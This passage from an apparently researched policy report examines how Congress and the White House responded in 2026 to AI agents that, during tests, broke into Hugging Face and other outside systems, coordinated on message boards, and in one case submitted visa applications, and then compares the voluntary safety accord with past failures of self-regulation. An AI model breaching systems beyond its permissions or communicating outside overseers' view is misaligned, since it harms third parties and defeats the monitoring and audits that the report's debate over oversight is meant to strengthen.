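OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Two days later, Casar called the reply "insufficient". He wrote that OpenAI had not released the logs and had mentioned earlier incidents in May and June only in a footnote, without describing or counting them. It also had not said how it had classified the models under its safety framework, or whether it had told law enforcement about the break-in. Anthropic, whose models had also reached outside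 systems during tests, replied separately. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that neither company had been as open as the members had asked.

Casar and 18 other Democrats also urged Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings where the chief executives would testify under oath, Common Dreams reported.

### The dispute over the outside audit

METR and Redwood had only six days of supervised access, according to Casar, and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not investigate the agents' use of message boards from May onwards or the reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

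Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the same issue on 9 September. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and let the investigators see data from only one week (Blumenthal, 2026). His account differs from Casar's, possibly because one of the sources confused the six days of access with the period the data covered. In both accounts, the investigators saw only part of the operation.

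Blumenthal had further evidence that the operation was wider than OpenAI had acknowledged. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. They suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that although outsiders saw the break-in as a big warning, "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

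He gave Altman until 24 September to answer seven questions. Among other things, he asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information, and why it had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after describing the model as "less monitorable". Blumenthal concluded that the country needed mandatory independent audits.

A company can have good reasons to restrict an audit, since detailed logs of a successful attack might help someone repeat it. But lawmakers had been asking for outside checks since 2023 because they did not want to depend on a company's own account. If the company decides which weeks the auditors see, lawmakers still depend on it to choose the right ones.

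Two more senators made demands of OpenAI the next day. Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he also raised experts' warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess OpenAI's models.

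OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, responded to both senators in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report on what happened". But Hawley had complained about what OpenAI left out of its disclosures, and Van Hollen wanted access for government experts, which a published report could not provide.

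### The October letter on whistleblowers

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI said it fired them for breaching its policy on sensitive information, and denied punishing them for speaking up about safety. The three said they had never given its confidential information to outsiders. The House members asked exactly what the researchers had shared, and with whom.

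The October letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In August the House Democrats had asked OpenAI directly whether anyone had warned it of such an incident, and according to the letter, its reply did not mention these warnings. If the newspaper's report is accurate, this is the most serious omission lawmakers identified in 2026, because OpenAI left out facts its leaders already knew when it answered a direct question.

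The members wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress had not passed, would have made much of that protection law. They also asked OpenAI to continue its pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight existed. OpenAI later said it had paused this work from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause may have ended four weeks before the members wrote. No law required the company to tell Congress when it paused or resumed the work.

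On the day of the letter, OpenAI offered a new assurance. It had replayed the records of the break-in through its new monitoring system, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew how this attack unfolded, an advantage they will not have with the next one.

### The competing bills

Lawmakers had several ways to replace such assurances with legal duties, and by mid-September none had enough support to pass.

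| Bill or draft | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers give the Energy Department information before release; the department evaluates the risk of incidents | Introduced in 2025, without enough support for a floor vote |
| Senate draft on catastrophic risks | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, preemption | Talks at a standstill |
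| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, with Schatz | New safety board sets enforceable standards and sees models before release | Blocked on 29 September |
| House bill on frontier models | Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety frameworks, three-year preemption | Introduced, without enough support for a floor vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Models must have a shutdown mechanism that the government can order a company to use | Introduced, without enough support for a floor vote |
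| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets safety rules | Announced |

The risk evaluation bill would have the government collect evidence that companies can currently choose whether to share. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the Energy Department would gather data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control over a model. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". He went further in a newspaper article on 29 September, calling for mandatory testing before release on national security grounds.

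In early September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called a draft bill the most likely route to a law that year. The draft came from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that it would give companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cruz described its subject more narrowly, as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. According to Semafor, frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the text before the public could see it.

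The negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By 29 September their talks had stopped (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the committee could not consider the bill until after the November election, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have to report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

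These terms were stricter than those of Warner's earlier bill, the Secure AI Development Act, announced on 21 July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that the July bill would have required testing before deployment but made incident reporting voluntary. Between the two bills, lawmakers spent two months trying to get details of the break-in from OpenAI, which probably helps explain why Warner's new bill made reporting compulsory.

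### Cruz's objection

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports his reasons. He said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards had to deal with the growing "patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and that a robust law needed both parties.

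Warner answered the charge of overreach by saying he had made the bill "as pared down as possible". He argued that if the country failed on safety, it might never get to other questions about AI, such as its effects on jobs. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told the Senate that the bill could be part of a wider effort to keep AI under control.

Cruz's objection to haste was well founded, because the bill did not yet have a number and senators rarely pass major regulation by unanimous consent. Warner probably expected an objection and wanted to make an opponent state one publicly. Cruz's complaint about closed lawmaking was weaker, because his own draft was still unpublished. Relying on judges, as he preferred, would give companies a neutral check on a powerful agency, but a court might struggle to settle a technical dispute within the 45 days before a release.

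Preemption is a harder question. Following different rules in many states imposes extra costs on developers that may do little for safety, and one good federal law would avoid them. But if the federal law is weak, people in California and New York lose protections they already have. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption for that reason. Yet the Senate draft that Stan describes would let the government block a dangerous model, which California's SB 53 does not, so replacing state laws with that draft might have left the public better protected.

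None of Cruz's reasons depended on believing what any company said about its safety work, so his objection shows no sign of reliance under the four-step test. It is also doubtful that a bill this new was a realistic option. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The White House published a voluntary accord with company leaders on the afternoon of the objection.

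### What lawmakers said about trust

Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who led the senators' 2024 letter to OpenAI and co-sponsored Warner's bill, raised the issue of trust most directly. He asked the Senate whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would voluntarily regulate themselves instead of maximising their value. His argument was about incentives, so it would apply even if every chief executive were honest.

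Some lawmakers criticised Congress for waiting but did not discuss their own decisions. Warner said in July that the worst national security failures often came when officials saw a threat and did nothing "until after a crisis". In September he told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

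In these remarks, lawmakers blamed delay and dysfunction, not deception by executives. That may be partly because the most vocal critics had relied little on executives' assurances. Blumenthal had wanted a law since 2023, and Schatz had asked in 2024 for evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises. An admission of misplaced trust would mean more from someone who had opposed regulation because of what companies said, but opponents such as Cruz gave other reasons for their position.

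Johnson came closest to defending trust in the companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). As Speaker, he had great influence over whether House bills reached a vote, so his belief could have affected the outcome. But he said in the same remarks that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. He also dismissed the industry's warnings about human extinction as overstated, so he was not simply accepting what executives said.

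Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, took a middle position. He rejected President Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", but wanted companies to work out their own rules first. Congress could then turn some of those rules into law, with consequences for breaking them. This plan relies more on companies' expertise than on their good faith, though it would leave them unregulated until Congress acted.

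### Executives ask for rules

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were publicly seeking more government oversight, while Trump led the opposition and Johnson mostly deferred to him. A member of Congress who took the executives' warnings seriously would have had more reason to pass a law, so reassurance from executives cannot by itself explain why Congress did nothing that autumn. Trump's opposition, disagreements over preemption and the approaching election are better explanations.

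Not all the executives had endorsed strict rules. Stanciuc reported that in June Altman opposed mandatory approval before release, so Warner's board would have had more power than he wanted then. Companies could also support regulation in public while asking for weaker terms in their comments on the Senate draft, although nobody has published those comments.

After the election, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators who responded. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, called for independent examiners inside the companies and asked, "why are we waiting with AI?" Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until the next year. Van Hollen said that Congress had to step up, and Bernie Sanders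 of Vermont called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

California had already sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over internal records, possibly including the logs that House members requested in August.

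## Why did the White House accept self-policing again in September 2026?

President Trump had already promised not to restrict AI when the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord with him on 29 September 2026. Their assurances therefore were probably not the reason he decided against binding rules. They may have influenced the arrangement he accepted instead, in which each company checks its own models, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board.

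### What the six companies signed

The accord came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models hacked outside systems during tests. It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, including the principle that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company agreed to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

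1. internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. an internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
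4. an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the teams' and auditors' reports.

The final paragraph adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, without giving a date or a condition.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Sam Altman, who had given Congress most of OpenAI's assurances since 2023, was speaking at its developer conference that day.

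Most of the more than 30 people who sat at the table with Trump signed nothing. New Vision notes that Microsoft stayed out, although it builds its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Inflection also did not join, so three of the seven companies behind the original 2023 pledges are missing. The accord may have required little new work from the companies that did join. Rugaber and colleagues point out that these companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

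### Trump's reasons

Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the executives "understand that they have to self-police". He called the accord "morally binding". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, he compared it to a constitution and said that "the biggest people in the world signed that".

In these remarks he based his trust on who the executives were and what they understood, and did not mention whether their companies had kept earlier promises. An executive's stature does give a promise some weight, because breaking one made publicly to a president risks embarrassment and the president's anger. But powerful people can also resist pressure more easily, and the day's news gave a reason for caution. While Altman was on stage, the New York Times published its report on the warnings that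 OpenAI executives had brushed aside before the Hugging Face break-in (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump also had reasons unrelated to trust. Earlier that day, at the launch of a government chatbot, he had said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology bigger than the industrial revolution, and had promised not to support calls for "guardrails". He described AI as a race with China with no "second place". The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do more with China because the United States was ahead.

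Some of the executives whose assurances Trump accepted were less satisfied with the accord than he was. Amodei called it "a start". He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Musk said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". Rishi Sunak used almost the same image in 2023 to explain why governments should test models themselves. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, was more enthusiastic, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

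### The accord and the 2023 commitments

Trump's accord and the pledges that President Biden obtained are both voluntary, but they cover different things.

| | 2023 White House commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Eight pledges, from red-teaming and security to watermarks and public reports | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Scope | Mostly new models more powerful than existing ones | Frontier models, during training and deployment |
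| Outside checks | Outside experts help test models, but nobody checks compliance | An external auditor assesses each company's controls |
| Dates | No deadlines | None in the text; first deadlines agreed in December |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Link to later law | A "first step", with an executive order already in preparation | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |

The 2026 accord is stronger in two ways. It covers models in training, while the 2023 pledge on red-teaming applied to major releases. This matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. The accord also brings in an outsider to check whether a company's controls work, which was nobody's job under the earlier pledges.

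But the companies promised much less openness than in 2023, when they agreed to publish a report on each major new model and to share information about risks with governments. The 2026 accord's four layers contain neither promise, and the auditor reports its findings to the company's board. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories only because the companies had published so much about their models. Anyone trying to score the 2026 signatories may have little published material to use.

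The two administrations differed most in what they planned to do next. Biden's was already preparing a binding order, while Trump had ruled out restrictions that morning and left open only the possibility of a law at some unspecified later date.

### The task force and the December deadlines

On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to lead it.

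The task force's first action went beyond self-policing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. An incident at Anthropic, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, prompted the directive, according to a State Department spokesman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

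None of the accord's four layers had required companies to tell the government about incidents, so within two weeks of praising self-policing, the administration was asking for more than the accord required. Gold calls this a rare effort by Trump's officials to exert more power over AI developers.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

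On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

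These dates make the accord easier to check. On New Year's Day, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a clear deadline. The later steps are looser. The companies aim to hold a meeting but have not promised to, and "minimum internal standards" could be demanding or trivial depending on who writes them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

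The order of the deadlines is another problem. A board committee that meets at the end of January may have no outside findings to review, because its auditor may have started work only a month before. The task force is due to finish about two weeks later, so it could easily have to advise Trump on whether self-policing works before anyone has completed an audit.

The government has its own check, but it is also voluntary. The Commerce Department reviews leading models, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all taken part. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at an independent division of the department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get a warning to the president's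 staff faster, but it could also expose the centre's experts to pressure from people who have promised not to slow the industry down.

### Who audits the companies, and who could punish them?

The accord depends heavily on external auditors, but its signatories did not define what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, welcomes the commitment to outside assessment but argues that two developers could meet it with audits of vastly different rigour. An audit firm might assess controls it had helped to design. A developer might also agree a narrow scope with its auditor, and customers might then mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for approval of the whole system.

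Desai has a financial interest in this argument. She is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends would probably bring firms like hers more work. But readers can confirm the gap themselves, because the passage on auditors uses the word "independent" without explaining it.

OpenAI had reportedly set the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack, a recent example of the problem she describes. A company can still set such terms under the accord, since it picks the auditor and nobody else has a say in what the auditor sees. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law defines independence for those auditors and regulators can punish any who lack it.

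Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish a company that ignored the principles. He considered the audit the strongest part of the accord but said it would not stop incidents. That seems too pessimistic, because an audit could prevent an incident if it found weak monitoring in time and the company acted on the finding. Barbry also acknowledged that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing.

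Other laws may provide some of the missing penalties. California's SB 53 would apply if a company wrote these controls into its published safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission could act against false claims about audits, although its chairman now helps lead the task force working with the companies.

Critics quoted by Rugaber and colleagues want much more than the accord provides. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate,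 and said that companies also need that freedom to improve safety.

The administration's fullest defence came from Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who helps lead the task force. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that had unintended consequences. This is a fair objection to a law that specifies technical details, such as a computing threshold that developers soon find a way around, but a weaker one to making the accord itself law. A duty to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee is unlikely to become obsolete when the next model arrives.

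Kupor and other officials also believe that securities law gives audits and board reports consequences severe enough to rival government oversight. A director who has read an alarming audit cannot later claim ignorance, and a company that hides one from investors may face lawsuits. But securities law mainly protects investors. A warning to OpenAI's shareholders, for example, would not have helped Hugging Face. A company can also often satisfy the law by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its planned share sale warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

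Speed at first seems a better argument for the accord, but the first deadline falls three months after the signing, about as long as Biden's White House took to get from the first pledges to a binding order. The companies did sign the accord in a day, while Senator Warner's bill failed that same afternoon because one senator objected.

### Trust or a prior wish not to regulate?

The accord meets the first condition of the four-step test because it is a signed and dated assurance with stated actions. It also meets the third condition, that a binding rule was a realistic option. Trump could have issued an order like Biden's without a vote in Congress, or backed the Senate negotiators whose talks had stalled. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States had declined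 to sign.

The timing casts doubt on whether the second condition was met. Trump knew of the accord when he signed it, but he had already stated his decision. Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* on 25 September that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Executives may have reassured him privately before then, but there is no public evidence that this led him to that view.

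On the fourth condition, Trump would probably have refused binding rules even if nobody had signed the accord. He had already revoked Biden's order and acted against state AI laws, and he could have made the same arguments about growth and China without the accord.

Trump's treatment of the executives also suggests that personal trust was not decisive. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's movement, yet Amodei's company received the same freedom to police itself as the others. Before the meeting, industry leaders had suggested that they should slow down or risk losing control of the technology. If Trump had deferred to their judgement, he would have taken those warnings as seriously as their promises, but he accepted the part of their message that agreed with what he already wanted to do.

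Both explanations are partly right. His wish not to regulate explains why there was no rule, and his confidence in the executives helps explain why he was willing to let them choose their own auditors. Whether or not he believed the accord, it also gave him an answer to public fears about AI five weeks before an election.

The administration was divided, so Trump might have accepted a binding rule if the companies had promised nothing. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development. If Bessent or Wiles had proposed a binding rule in September and dropped it once the companies agreed to sign, the accord would have replaced a real alternative. If the task force proposes in February to make the four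 steps law and Trump agrees, it will be harder to argue that he would have rejected a binding rule whatever the companies had promised.

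## Which regulators in other industries admitted that they had trusted firms too much?

Under the September 2026 accord, AI companies check their own work, as banks, websites and aircraft makers had done to some degree. Some officials who oversaw those industries later said that they or their agencies had trusted firms too much. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made the best-known admission in 2008, but he conceded less than people often think. The heads of Britain's financial regulator went further, calling their agency's whole approach mistaken. The US Federal Trade Commission gave up on self-regulation of online privacy in 2000 without saying that it had been wrong to try it.

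### Greenspan and the self-interest of banks

Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for more than 18 years until 2006. He opposed government regulation of most derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Critics thought he should have used the Fed's legal power to curb irresponsible mortgage lending.

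Henry Waxman, the Democrat who chaired the House oversight committee, questioned former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan on 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. According to the hearing record published by the U.S. Congress, Waxman read Greenspan's old statements back to him. In 1997 Greenspan had seen no need for government to regulate derivatives traded privately between firms. Earlier in 2008 he had written that bank loan officers knew far more about the risks than bank regulators did. Waxman asked if he had been wrong, and Greenspan said, "Partially."

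Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, said he had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations", especially banks, made them best able to protect their own shareholders. He also said he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works, after what he described as 40 years of evidence that it worked very well.

Greenspan had relied on a theory about incentives, not an assurance, so his case would fail the four-step test. He did not say that any bank had misled him or broken a promise. The theory still matters for AI, because people who favour self-policing often argue that a company will avoid a disaster that would ruin it. That argument should have held easily for banks, since a reckless bank destroys its own shareholders' money. But if an AI company's model helped someone attack a hospital, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

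Greenspan defended most of his record in the same hearing. He said that derivatives were working well apart from credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults and which barely existed when the main debate began in 1999. On mortgages, he recalled that Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, had raised concerns with him around 2000 about predatory lending. Greenspan doubted that intervention would succeed. He expected a subcommittee to bring proposals to the full board, but none arrived. He also said he had voted for virtually every regulatory action the board took up. Waxman replied that he could not have voted on rules that nobody put before the board.

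Greenspan did reluctantly accept one new rule, which would make firms that bundle loans into securities keep a meaningful share of those securities. He proposed it in his opening statement, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2008). Many firms had sold the securities so quickly that they never expected to lose their own money, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could pay. Congress adopted a version of the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which generally requires such firms to keep at least 5% of the risk. Greenspan had become less apologetic by April of that year, when he spent more than two hours defending the Fed and his own record, according to PBS NewsHour's *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-up to Financial Crisis* (2010).

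### Cox and a programme that banks could leave

A programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was much closer to a voluntary commitment. The SEC set it up in 2004 to supervise the parent companies of large investment banks. No agency had specific legal authority to regulate those parent companies. The five banks that took part, according to the Daily Herald, were Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns. SEC staff inspected them, but each bank could leave the programme at any time.

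Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008 and was sold to a rival. On 26 September the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published two critical reports. According to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?*, the watchdog found that the agency had repeatedly missed warning signs at the bank. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the agency's voluntary programme for supervising investment banks the same day.

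In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He called the programme "fundamentally flawed from the beginning" and said the banks' freedom to leave had weakened its perceived mandate.

Cox arrived at the SEC in August 2005, so he was not there at the beginning. He also attributed the inspector general's main findings to the lack of legal authority, which shifted the blame from his own staff to Congress. That explains only part of what went wrong, because an agency doesn't need a new statute to notice a warning sign in information it already has.

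A month later, Cox told Waxman's committee that he would now question every assumption behind the programme, above all its reliance on international capital standards that banks everywhere used. Those standards, he noted, had proved inadequate for commercial banks too. Supervision of commercial banks was compulsory, so making the SEC's programme compulsory would not have been enough if it had kept the same standards.

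The announcement was also easy to make by then, because the programme had almost no firms left to supervise. Lehman had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had chosen five days earlier to become bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision.

### Britain's Financial Services Authority

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British banks from 2001, had ample legal powers, unlike the SEC in its voluntary programme. It trusted managers because it thought that was good regulation. *The Turner Review* (2009), by Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in autumn 2008, sets out the beliefs behind this approach. One was that markets generally correct themselves. Another was that senior managers understood their business's risks better than regulators did and "can be relied on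 to make appropriate decisions", as long as they had proper systems and skilled staff.

FSA supervisors checked that a bank had the right committees, procedures and reporting lines, and seldom challenged its strategy. Turner called the label "light touch" a caricature and said the agency had never used it. The agency had clear rules and often used its enforcement powers. But he concluded that even where staff had done their jobs well, they had not been aggressive enough in demanding changes to excessively risky businesses.

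He was harsher to MPs. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) quotes him saying that in supervising HBOS, a large bank that needed rescuing, the FSA had competently applied a philosophy that was "in retrospect, mistaken". He said Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007, was different because the FSA had also failed to meet its own professional standards there.

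The FSA relied on firms' judgment when it approved senior bankers. The law required it to approve people for important posts, but Hector Sants, its chief executive, told the committee that it had looked mainly at honesty and left firms to assess competence. It adopted that policy after a long debate in which the industry was "very, very clear" that firms should judge competence themselves. From December 2001 the FSA received about 51,700 applications, investigated 616 in detail and refused four. Applicants withdrew another 75. The rest may have been competent, but the FSA could not have known because it had not assessed their competence.

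Sants promised more "intrusive" supervision in a speech on 12 March 2009, extracts of which appear in Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009). He still thought most people in the markets were decent, but said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles" and that people should be "very frightened" of the FSA.

Sants made his plainest admission in another speech, reported in StrategicRISK's *The head of the FSA outlines future of financial services regulation*. He said the crisis had shown that "we can no longer rely on senior management judgements", and that the FSA would make its own judgements about managers' decisions and act if it saw danger. However, he also said in March 2009 that the banks' senior managers were ultimately responsible for what had happened.

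The FSA had begun to change before either speech. It planned to hire 280 more supervisors and specialists by the end of 2009, increasing its supervisory capacity by 30%. It also planned to review the largest banks at least every two years instead of every three, and to interview candidates for top posts about their competence. In 2013 Parliament abolished the agency and divided its work between two new regulators.

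Turner's own evidence gives reason to doubt that closer supervision would have prevented the crisis. The main American bank regulator had more than 30 staff permanently inside a bank as large as Citibank. After its reforms, the FSA would have 10 to 20 for a major British bank, with none permanently on site. Yet American banks had failed too, while Canada, whose supervisors worked much as Britain's did, had escaped the worst. Another risk of close supervision, which the economist Andrew Lilico raised with the Treasury Committee, was that investors might stop checking banks themselves once a regulator appeared to vouch for them. Governor Newsom expressed a similar worry about a "false sense of security" when he vetoed SB 1047.

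### The Federal Trade Commission and online privacy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, provides the clearest example of an agency setting a test for self-regulation and then applying it. In 1998, in the early years of the commercial internet, it found that 92% of a broad sample of commercial websites collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The commission asked Congress for a law to protect children, which passed that year. It said it was hopeful about self-regulation for everyone else and advised Congress to wait, but warned that it might need more authority unless the industry could show that effective programmes covered most sites.

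In 1999, a majority of the FTC's commissioners gave the industry more time. In February and March 2000, FTC staff examined 335 sites chosen at random from the country's busiest, and 91 of the 100 most popular. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) measures the sites' privacy statements against four principles: telling people what information a site collects, letting them choose how it is used, letting them see and correct it, and keeping it secure.

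| What the sites did | Random sample | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Addressed all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulatory privacy programme | 8% | 45% |

The commission voted three to two to ask Congress to make all four principles law for consumer websites. It praised industry leaders but concluded that their efforts "alone have not been sufficient", since nothing made other companies do the same. In a press release, the FTC (2000) called the number of sites that met basic standards "far too low".

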